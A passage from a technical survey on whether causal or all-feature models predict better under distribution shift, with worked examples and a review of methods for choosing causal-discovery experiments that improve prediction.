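Incomplete causal groups probably explain the worst results. For hospital mortality, the causal group contains age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, but no vital signs. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of parents, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their conservative rule may leave out parents. The arguably causal group is a fairer test, but it can include effects of the target, so outperforming it does not show that the model trained on all features would outperform one trained on the parents.

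Hidden causes can make non-causal features useful. In the earlier example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, with X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise. Add a feature W = H + noise, with noise of variance 1, which has no effect on Y. Least squares then gives the predictor 1.4X + 0.8W. The table shows the risks if H rises by t, or if A takes the fixed value t:

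| Predictor | H rises by t | A is fixed at t |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient of X | 5 + 4t² | 5 |
| Least squares on X | 3.67 + 1.78t² | 3.22 + 0.44t² |
| Least squares on X and W | 2.60 + 0.64t² | 2.44 + 0.16t² |

When the hidden cause shifts, the model with W is best at every t. When only A shifts, including W doubles the shift at which the causal coefficient becomes the better predictor, from 2 to 4. In their ablation study, Nastl and Hardt found features that could play the role of W. For instance, removing an individual's state lowered out-of-domain accuracy for hypertension, and they suggest that the state reflects socio-economic conditions.

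Non-causal relations can also be stable. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a biomarker that shares a biological cause with a disease. If the cause affects both through stable biological mechanisms, a model that uses the biomarker might transfer well to other demographic groups.

Mild shifts are a less complete explanation, because some of the domains differ greatly. The accuracy of always predicting the same class changes by 22 percentage points between domains in the poverty task and by 18 in the college task, although by only 1.4 for hypertension. The comparison depends on whether the shift affects the features that the all-feature model relies on. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, with shifts of up to 10 in different parts of a graph, causal features did better than all features only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

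Some of the domains also violate the theory's assumptions. Nastl and Hardt list obesity among the arguable causes of hypertension, but they train on people of low or normal weight and test on people who are overweight or obese. The domain then affects hypertension, so the relation between hypertension and its other causes, even taken together, may differ between training and test.

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, because their datasets probably don't meet its assumptions. They offer one theoretical reason for using all features, which is that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but weights that depend on the target can change the best classifier. For example, if 60% of patients with certain features are ill in the training domain,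 and the ratio of ill to healthy patients with those features is halved in the target domain, the share who are ill falls to 43% and the best prediction changes from ill to healthy.

### A later study with the same feature groups

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reused the feature groups on eight TableShift tasks. They attribute the advantage of all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. *When Shifts Happen*, their slides for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, includes these average out-of-domain accuracies:

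| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (MLP) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX, which penalizes differences in risk between domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal group is clearly the worst in every row, but for three of the five methods, the arguably causal group is ahead of all features by 0.5 to 1.2 points. These results are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning, so the differences may reflect the settings more than causality. With group robust optimization, for example, adding the remaining features lowered accuracy in the training domains too, from 83.8% to 78.4%. XGBoost had the highest accuracy with every feature group, and its accuracy was nearly the same with either of the two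 larger groups.

There is weaker evidence that hidden confounding is the cause. Reddy and colleagues measure concept shift as the information that the domain carries about the target once the features are known. For a yes-or-no target, this cannot exceed 1 bit, but their estimates for seven of the eight tasks are between 1.88 and 2.13. Even correct estimates could not distinguish a hidden confounder from a change in the target's own mechanism.

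They also claim to prove that, under such confounding, a model's predictive information depends only on how informative its features are within each domain and how fully it uses them. The proof assumes inequalities that do not always hold. Suppose a hidden cause has a different value in each of two domains and completely determines both X and Y. X then predicts Y perfectly in the pooled data but carries no information about Y within either domain.

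Their simulations do support the more modest claim that proxies help. In one, Y rises with X within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives the opposite trend. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden confounder improved predictions in new domains.

### Where causal methods might win

Nastl and Hardt think that proponents of causal methods now have to provide real benchmarks where these methods succeed, and they suggest some places to look. One is a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, intended to identify patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low risk in the training data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which they would not get at home. Choosing causal features would not solve this problem, because asthma would itself count as a cause of death from pneumonia. The analyst needs to know that the treatment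 will change and to model its effect.

After a hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models trained on the raw measurements in its intensive care records became much less accurate, while models that grouped measurements of the same quantity into clinical concepts stayed fairly accurate. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling only if the concepts reflect causal relationships. They also mention promising results on image datasets, including one of wild animals.

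On other real data, methods that select stable predictors have outperformed models trained on all features, in the Alzheimer's study by Liu and colleagues and the light tunnel experiment by Kühne and colleagues. Both studies compared worst-case performance, whereas Nastl and Hardt report one overall accuracy for the held-out data in each task.

Researchers can make the shift in a simulated benchmark as strong as they like. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a task with five classes and an attribute that matches the class with probability 0.9 in one training domain, 1.0 in the other, and 0 in the test domain. A classifier that relied on the attribute would do very well in training and fail almost completely in testing. The benchmark is therefore useful for checking whether a method can ignore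 an unstable feature, but not for estimating how often such reversals happen in practice.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

An analyst who wants to know which approach suits their own data could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the feature sets in advance.** Write down the causal set and the reasons for it before looking at any target results. Include the stable blanket as well as the parents, since a stable effect of the target may be worth keeping. If the set is small, add random sets of the same size to separate the value of causal knowledge from the cost of having fewer features.
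2. **Use the same learners and tuning for every set.** Give each set the same number of trials and choose the settings without target labels. Include at least one learner that selects features itself, such as XGBoost, and one that does not.
3. **Hold out each domain in turn.** A single held-out region shows the effect of only one shift. Error bars that count only the people in that region leave out the variation between regions, which is usually the larger uncertainty for a model that will go somewhere new.
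4. **Report the average and the worst domain.** The two measures can rank the models differently.
5. **Include a constant predictor.** If a model does no better than always giving the majority class or the mean, its stability is worth nothing. With rare outcomes, balanced accuracy or a measure of ranking should accompany plain accuracy.
6. **Test whether the shift is strong enough.** Fit the all-feature model and the causal model again using plenty of labels from the held-out domain, and compare these versions with the ones trained on source data.

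Let H be the extra risk on the target domain from fitting the all-feature model to the source domain instead of the target. Let L be the increase in that risk from using only the causal features instead of all features, when both models are fitted to the target domain. The source-trained causal model cannot do better than the target-fitted one, so it can beat the source-trained all-feature model only if H is greater than L.

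In the four-feature example, where X1, X2 and X3 shift by t, H is t²/9. L is 0.17 for the set {X1, X2, X4} and 0.67 for the parents alone:

| Shift t | H | Can {X1, X2, X4} win? | Can the parents alone win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.44 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

If H is below L in every held-out domain, the all-feature model was certain to perform better, and the result supports using it only for shifts of that kind and size. The analyst can then resample the held-out cases to gradually weaken and then reverse a suspect feature's relation to the target, and report where the ranking of the models changes.

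## Choosing experiments that reduce the uncertainty that matters for prediction

If an all-feature model fails after a shift, the analyst may need causal knowledge that the existing data cannot provide but an experiment sometimes can. In the two-variable example with r = 0.8, graph A (Z causes Y) and graph B (Y causes Z) fit the observational data equally well. If a researcher sets Z to 2 for some patients, whatever its value would otherwise have been, Y will average 1.6 in these patients under graph A and 0 under graph B. Under B, setting Z removes the arrow from Y to Z and does not affect Y. Even with one patient, a researcher who guesses A if Y exceeds 0.8 and B otherwise will be right 91% of the time if A is true and 79% of the time if B is true.

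*Large-Scale Targeted Cause Discovery via Learning from Simulated Data* (2024) explains that if setting a variable changes the distribution of Y, the variable is a direct or indirect cause of Y. The intervention alone may not show whether the variable is a parent of Y. For example, raising the tobacco price would change the rate of lung disease, although the price affects the disease only through smoking. *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) therefore first finds the variables that affect Y when intervened on, then tests each of them for a direct edge to Y while adjusting for other causes.

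Learning the whole graph this way can take many experiments. With no hidden confounders and perfect control over each variable, N − 1 single-variable experiments are enough for N variables, according to *DODO* (2025). With hidden variables or selection bias, *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that the researcher may have to intervene on every variable. Finding only the parents of Y can take far fewer experiments. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) shows that a single intervention can be enough if it acts upstream of all the parents and the statistical test results are correct.

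### What an experiment is worth

For prediction, the value of an experiment is

expected risk of the best predictor now − expected risk of the best predictor after the result − cost,

where the second term is an average over the possible results. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this idea back to Blackwell's comparison of experiments by how much they reduce expected loss.

In the two-variable example, let Z shift by t = 2 and let graph A have probability 0.7. The best predictor now is the averaged one, with an expected risk of 0.944. After a decisive experiment, the analyst would use c = 0.8 if A is true and c = 0.16 if B is true, so the expected risk would be

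0.7 × 0.360 + 0.3 × 0.872 = 0.514.

The experiment is therefore worth 0.430 in squared error, before subtracting its cost. If one unit of squared error costs a hospital 10 euros per patient, a 20,000-euro experiment pays for itself after about 4,650 patients. The experiment also helps a hospital that minimizes its worst-case risk, lowering that risk from 1.16 to 0.87.

In general, a decisive experiment on this edge is worth

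p(1 − p) × r²t⁴/(1 + t²),

where p is the probability of A. At t = 0.5 it is worth only 0.007, because both graphs then recommend similar predictors.

An experiment that sometimes gives the wrong answer is worth less. How much less depends on whether the analyst can mix the two predictors or has to commit to one graph:

| How often the experiment is right | Value if the analyst can mix | Value if the analyst must commit |
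|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The first row has a zero because a result favouring B only lowers the probability of A from 70% to 50%, which gives no reason to switch. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) notes more generally that an observation can rule out hypotheses without changing what anyone should do. It recommends recording in advance which result would change the next action.

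Some experiments don't improve prediction even if they are perfectly accurate. Suppose the analyst of the hospital data is sure that smoking causes the disease but doesn't know whether the tobacco price affects smoking or smoking affects the price. The best feature sets are the same under both graphs for any shift that leaves the disease's own mechanism alone. If the two directions are equally likely, an experiment on this edge yields one bit of information about the graph, compared with 0.88 bits for the experiment on Z and Y. A researcher who wanted to learn as much as possible about the graph would therefore choose the experiment on this edge, even though it wouldn't improve prediction under these shifts.

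The value also depends on what the analyst knows about the shift. Suppose it is equally likely that Z's mechanism or Y's mechanism will change, again with t = 2. The analyst could run the experiment, ask the second hospital what will change, or do both:

| What the analyst learns | Reduction in expected risk |
|---|---|
| The graph | 0.05 |
| Which mechanism will change | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.34 |

The experiment has lost nearly nine tenths of its value. If each inquiry costs 0.12, the two are worthwhile only together, so an analyst who evaluates one step at a time would stop too early.

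### Active invariant causal prediction

Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, choose experiments that reveal the parents of Y. Their method, A-ICP, alternates experiments with invariant causal prediction (ICP). Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a variable and intervene on it.
2. Add the new data as another environment.
3. Retest the feature sets that have passed every invariance test so far, and return the features common to those that pass again.

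With T planned rounds, each test uses significance level α/T, which keeps the probability of a false parent in the final answer at or below α.

An intervention on a parent of Y is especially useful because, with enough data, every accepted set must then contain that parent. Gamella and Heinze-Deml propose three rules for finding such interventions, which the analyst can combine:

- **Markov rule:** intervene only on variables in the estimated Markov blanket of Y.
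- **Empty-set rule:** if the distribution of Y stays the same after an intervention, the variable is not a cause of Y, so do not choose it again.
- **Ratio rule:** skip any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets, because every cause of Y appears in at least half of them.

They compared these rules with choosing interventions at random on 300 simulated linear models with 12 variables. The empty-set rule did well with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per intervention. The Markov rule found some parents quickly but often missed others because the lasso had left them out of the estimated blanket. With weaker interventions, the empty-set rule could discard a true parent after a test failed to detect its effect, and random choice did better over many rounds.

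Finding the parents is a different goal from predicting well after a shift. Take the four-feature example, where X1 and X2 cause Y, and X3 and X4 are its effects. The existing environments differ only in X1, and the researcher can afford one more experiment that changes the mean of another variable. In the target domain, X1, X2 and X3 will each shift by 3. With unlimited data, the options are:

| Experiment on | ICP returns | Most predictive accepted set | Target risk of that set |
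|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X1 | All four | 1.33 |
| X2 | X1, X2 | All four | 1.33 |
| X3 | X1 | X1, X2, X4 | 0.50 |
| X4 | X1 | X1, X2, X3 | 2.75 |

The experiment on X2 is the best for finding the parents, but a predictor that uses only the parents has risk 1. The experiment on X3 reveals no new parent, but it does show which effect will shift, and this leads to half that risk. The experiment on X4 is harmful if the analyst then picks the most predictive accepted set, because it removes the one reliable effect and the predictor relies more on X3. For good predictions, it is better to experiment on variables whose mechanisms are likely to change, even if they don't cause Y.

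### Learning one feature of the graph

Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019), in *ABCD-Strategy*, let the researcher name the feature of the graph that matters, such as the parents of Y or whether one gene is downstream of another. The method chooses a batch of interventions as follows:

1. Draw bootstrap samples from the existing data, learn a graph from each one, and weight the graphs by how well they explain the data.
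2. For each possible intervention, simulate results from each graph.
3. Reweight the graphs after each simulated result, and calculate how uncertain the chosen feature would still be.
4. Add the intervention that reduces this uncertainty most, on average, and repeat until the batch is full.

Agrawal and colleagues' method measures uncertainty as entropy, so it optimizes for recovering the graph or some part of it. They prove that selecting experiments one at a time in this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their approximate objective. The proof applies only when the researcher wants the whole graph, but they conjecture that the result also holds for other features of the graph.

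A chain of 15 variables shows why the choice of feature matters. If the direction of every edge is unknown, the equivalence class has 15 graphs, one for each variable that could be the source of the chain. Bisection recovers the whole graph by intervening on the middle variable, which reveals on which side the source lies, then on the middle of that side, and so on. But if Y is the last variable in the chain, a predictor of Y depends only on the direction of the last edge, which a single intervention on Y's neighbour reveals. Bisection may need three steps to reveal it, and the first step does so with probability 8/15 if the 15 graphs are equally likely.

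In simulations with 11-variable chains and 30 samples, the median run with random interventions barely reduced the uncertainty, while ABCD reduced it substantially in every run. Agrawal and colleagues also tried to find the genes downstream of a given gene in a simulated ten-gene network. ABCD did better than random interventions for several central genes, but the results varied a lot because the dataset was small.

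Gamella and Heinze-Deml compared how well ABCD and A-ICP find the parents of Y, giving each method 1,000 observational samples and 10 samples per intervention. ABCD's estimates were closer to the truth after the first few interventions but still contained false parents after 50. A-ICP often returned an empty set at first and approached the correct answer later. ABCD's early guesses may be more useful for prediction than an empty set, although they could lead to large prediction errors if the false parents include a shifted child of Y.

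### Aiming at a causal effect

*Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) allows the query to be any quantity that a causal model determines, including the effect of an intervention. The method keeps a posterior over graphs and over the nonlinear functions that link the variables. It chooses which variable to set, and to what value, so that the result is as informative as possible about the query.

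In one test, the query was how X5 would respond if someone set X3 to a value between 2 and 5. The method started with five observations and collected three more in each experiment. Choosing experiments for this query gave the most accurate answers, followed by choosing them to learn the whole model. When nobody could manipulate X3, choosing experiments for the query had a clear advantage after about ten experiments. Such limits are common in practice. For example, a hospital cannot assign people to smoke but may be able to offer some of them help with quitting.

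Toth and colleagues plan one experiment at a time, whereas Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, train a neural network to plan a whole sequence. In each training round, they simulate a causal system, let the network run a series of experiments on it, and reward the network for how much the results reveal about the query. The trained network can then choose the next experiment immediately.

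Zhang and colleagues' introductory example has six variables, and the query is what happens to X5 and X6 if someone sets X3 to 10. A design for learning all the parameters intervenes on X1 and X2, while a design for the query intervenes on X3 and X2. The first design gave more information about the parameters but did much worse on the query. On simulated gene networks based on *E. coli*, planning for the query gave little advantage in the first three experiments and a large one by the tenth. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on real experimental data. The method also assumes that there are no hidden causes and that the real system resembles those in the simulations.

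Both methods choose experiments to learn as much as possible about a causal effect. In the two-variable example, knowing the average effect of Z on Y is enough to find the best predictor, so they would choose a useful experiment. But they measure success by information, which doesn't account for how much a remaining error would worsen predictions after a shift.

### Aiming at the risk after a shift

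None of these methods minimizes the risk of a predictor in a shifted domain. The closest work addresses related problems. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) chooses the sites of a trial to minimize the worst-case error when the trial's results are applied to a different population, but it estimates an average treatment effect. *Learning where to learn* (2025) chooses which training data to collect so that a model is accurate under other distributions, but it does not use a causal graph.

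An analyst could adapt ABCD's simulations to the purpose by changing what they measure:

1. List the plausible pairings of a graph with a shift, and give each a probability.
2. For each affordable experiment, simulate results under each graph.
3. After each simulated result, update the probabilities, find the predictor with the lowest expected risk, and record that risk.
4. Average the recorded risks, and subtract this average and the cost of the experiment from the current risk.

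The analyst runs the experiment with the highest value and stops when no experiment, or short sequence of experiments, has positive value. The simulations should include sequences because two inquiries may be worthwhile only together, as in the case above. This takes little computation for a linear model and a few candidate sets, but researchers would still have to test whether it works with estimated graphs and uncertain shifts.

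### Weak, imprecise and batched interventions

Many real interventions influence a variable without fixing its value. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) distinguishes structural interventions, which cut all the arrows into a variable, from parametric ones, which change its distribution and leave the arrows in place. A parametric intervention can still show whether graph A or graph B is correct. If a treatment raises Z by 1 on average, Y rises by 0.8 under A and stays the same under B. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% level, a researcher would need about 25 patients in each of two groups. If the treatment raises Z by only 0.25, the researcher would need about 390 patients in each group.

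Side effects on other variables are a more serious problem. Suppose the treatment that sets Z to 2 also directly raises Y by 1.6. Under graph B, Y then averages 1.6, which is what the analyst expected under graph A. An analyst who looked only at averages would always conclude that graph A is true, and the experiment would increase the expected risk from 0.94 to 1.13. A-ICP's answer stays valid if an intervention has side effects on other features, but not if it acts directly on Y.

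If an intervention may have missed its target, researchers can estimate the target along with the graph. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear Gaussian models. Its program found a solution and proved it optimal in 126 of 180 test problems, compared with 34 for a more direct formulation. An optimal fit can be wrong if the data are scarce, so researchers still need to check what a treatment changed.

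Laboratories often run experiments in batches, which saves time but means that early results cannot guide later choices in the same batch. In the 15-variable chain, a researcher who bisects needs to see each result before choosing the next variable. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes work on the trade-off between the number of batches and the total number of experiments, and on designs in which some variables cost more to manipulate than others. When Agrawal and colleagues put all the interventions in one batch, the median run of ABCD still reduced uncertainty as much as the best runs with random interventions.

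### Natural experiments, experts and target labels

Sometimes an outside event can stand in for an experiment. If one region raised its tobacco tax and a similar region did not, the analyst can check whether lung disease later became rarer where fewer people smoked. This separates "smoking causes disease" from "disease causes smoking" only if nothing else that affects the disease changed at the same time. Existing environments, such as the hospitals, factories and production lines that Wu and colleagues mention, can serve the same purpose if they differ in the variable in question. They cost little to use, but the analyst cannot control which variables differ or by how much.

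Asking an expert about an edge can take even fewer resources. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) chooses the question whose answer should change the graph posterior most. It favors questions for which the plausible graphs imply clearly different answers and the expert is unlikely to err. Asking an expert who is right 80% of the time about the edge between Z and Y would be worth 0.14 in the earlier table, about a third as much as a decisive experiment. As with experiments, the most informative question about the graph may be irrelevant to the predictor.

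The analyst can also label cases in the target domain, where a few labels can be enough to identify the better candidate. In the two-variable example with p = 0.7 and t = 2, if the analyst knows that Z will shift, an experiment on one patient is worth about 0.21 and one labelled target patient about 0.20, so the cheaper of the two is the better choice. If the analyst doesn't know whether Z or Y will shift, even a decisive experiment is worth only 0.05, while enough target labels would give the full 0.34 because they reveal the best predictor directly. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) studies which cases to label, in batches, when the first training data come from only one cluster of cases.

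Researchers can't collect labels from the target domain until it exists and doctors can confirm the outcomes, which may take years for a disease that progresses slowly. A company that sells a diagnostic model to 50 hospitals would also need labels from each one, but a single experiment on the effect of Z could help it choose a predictor for every hospital where Y's mechanism is the same.
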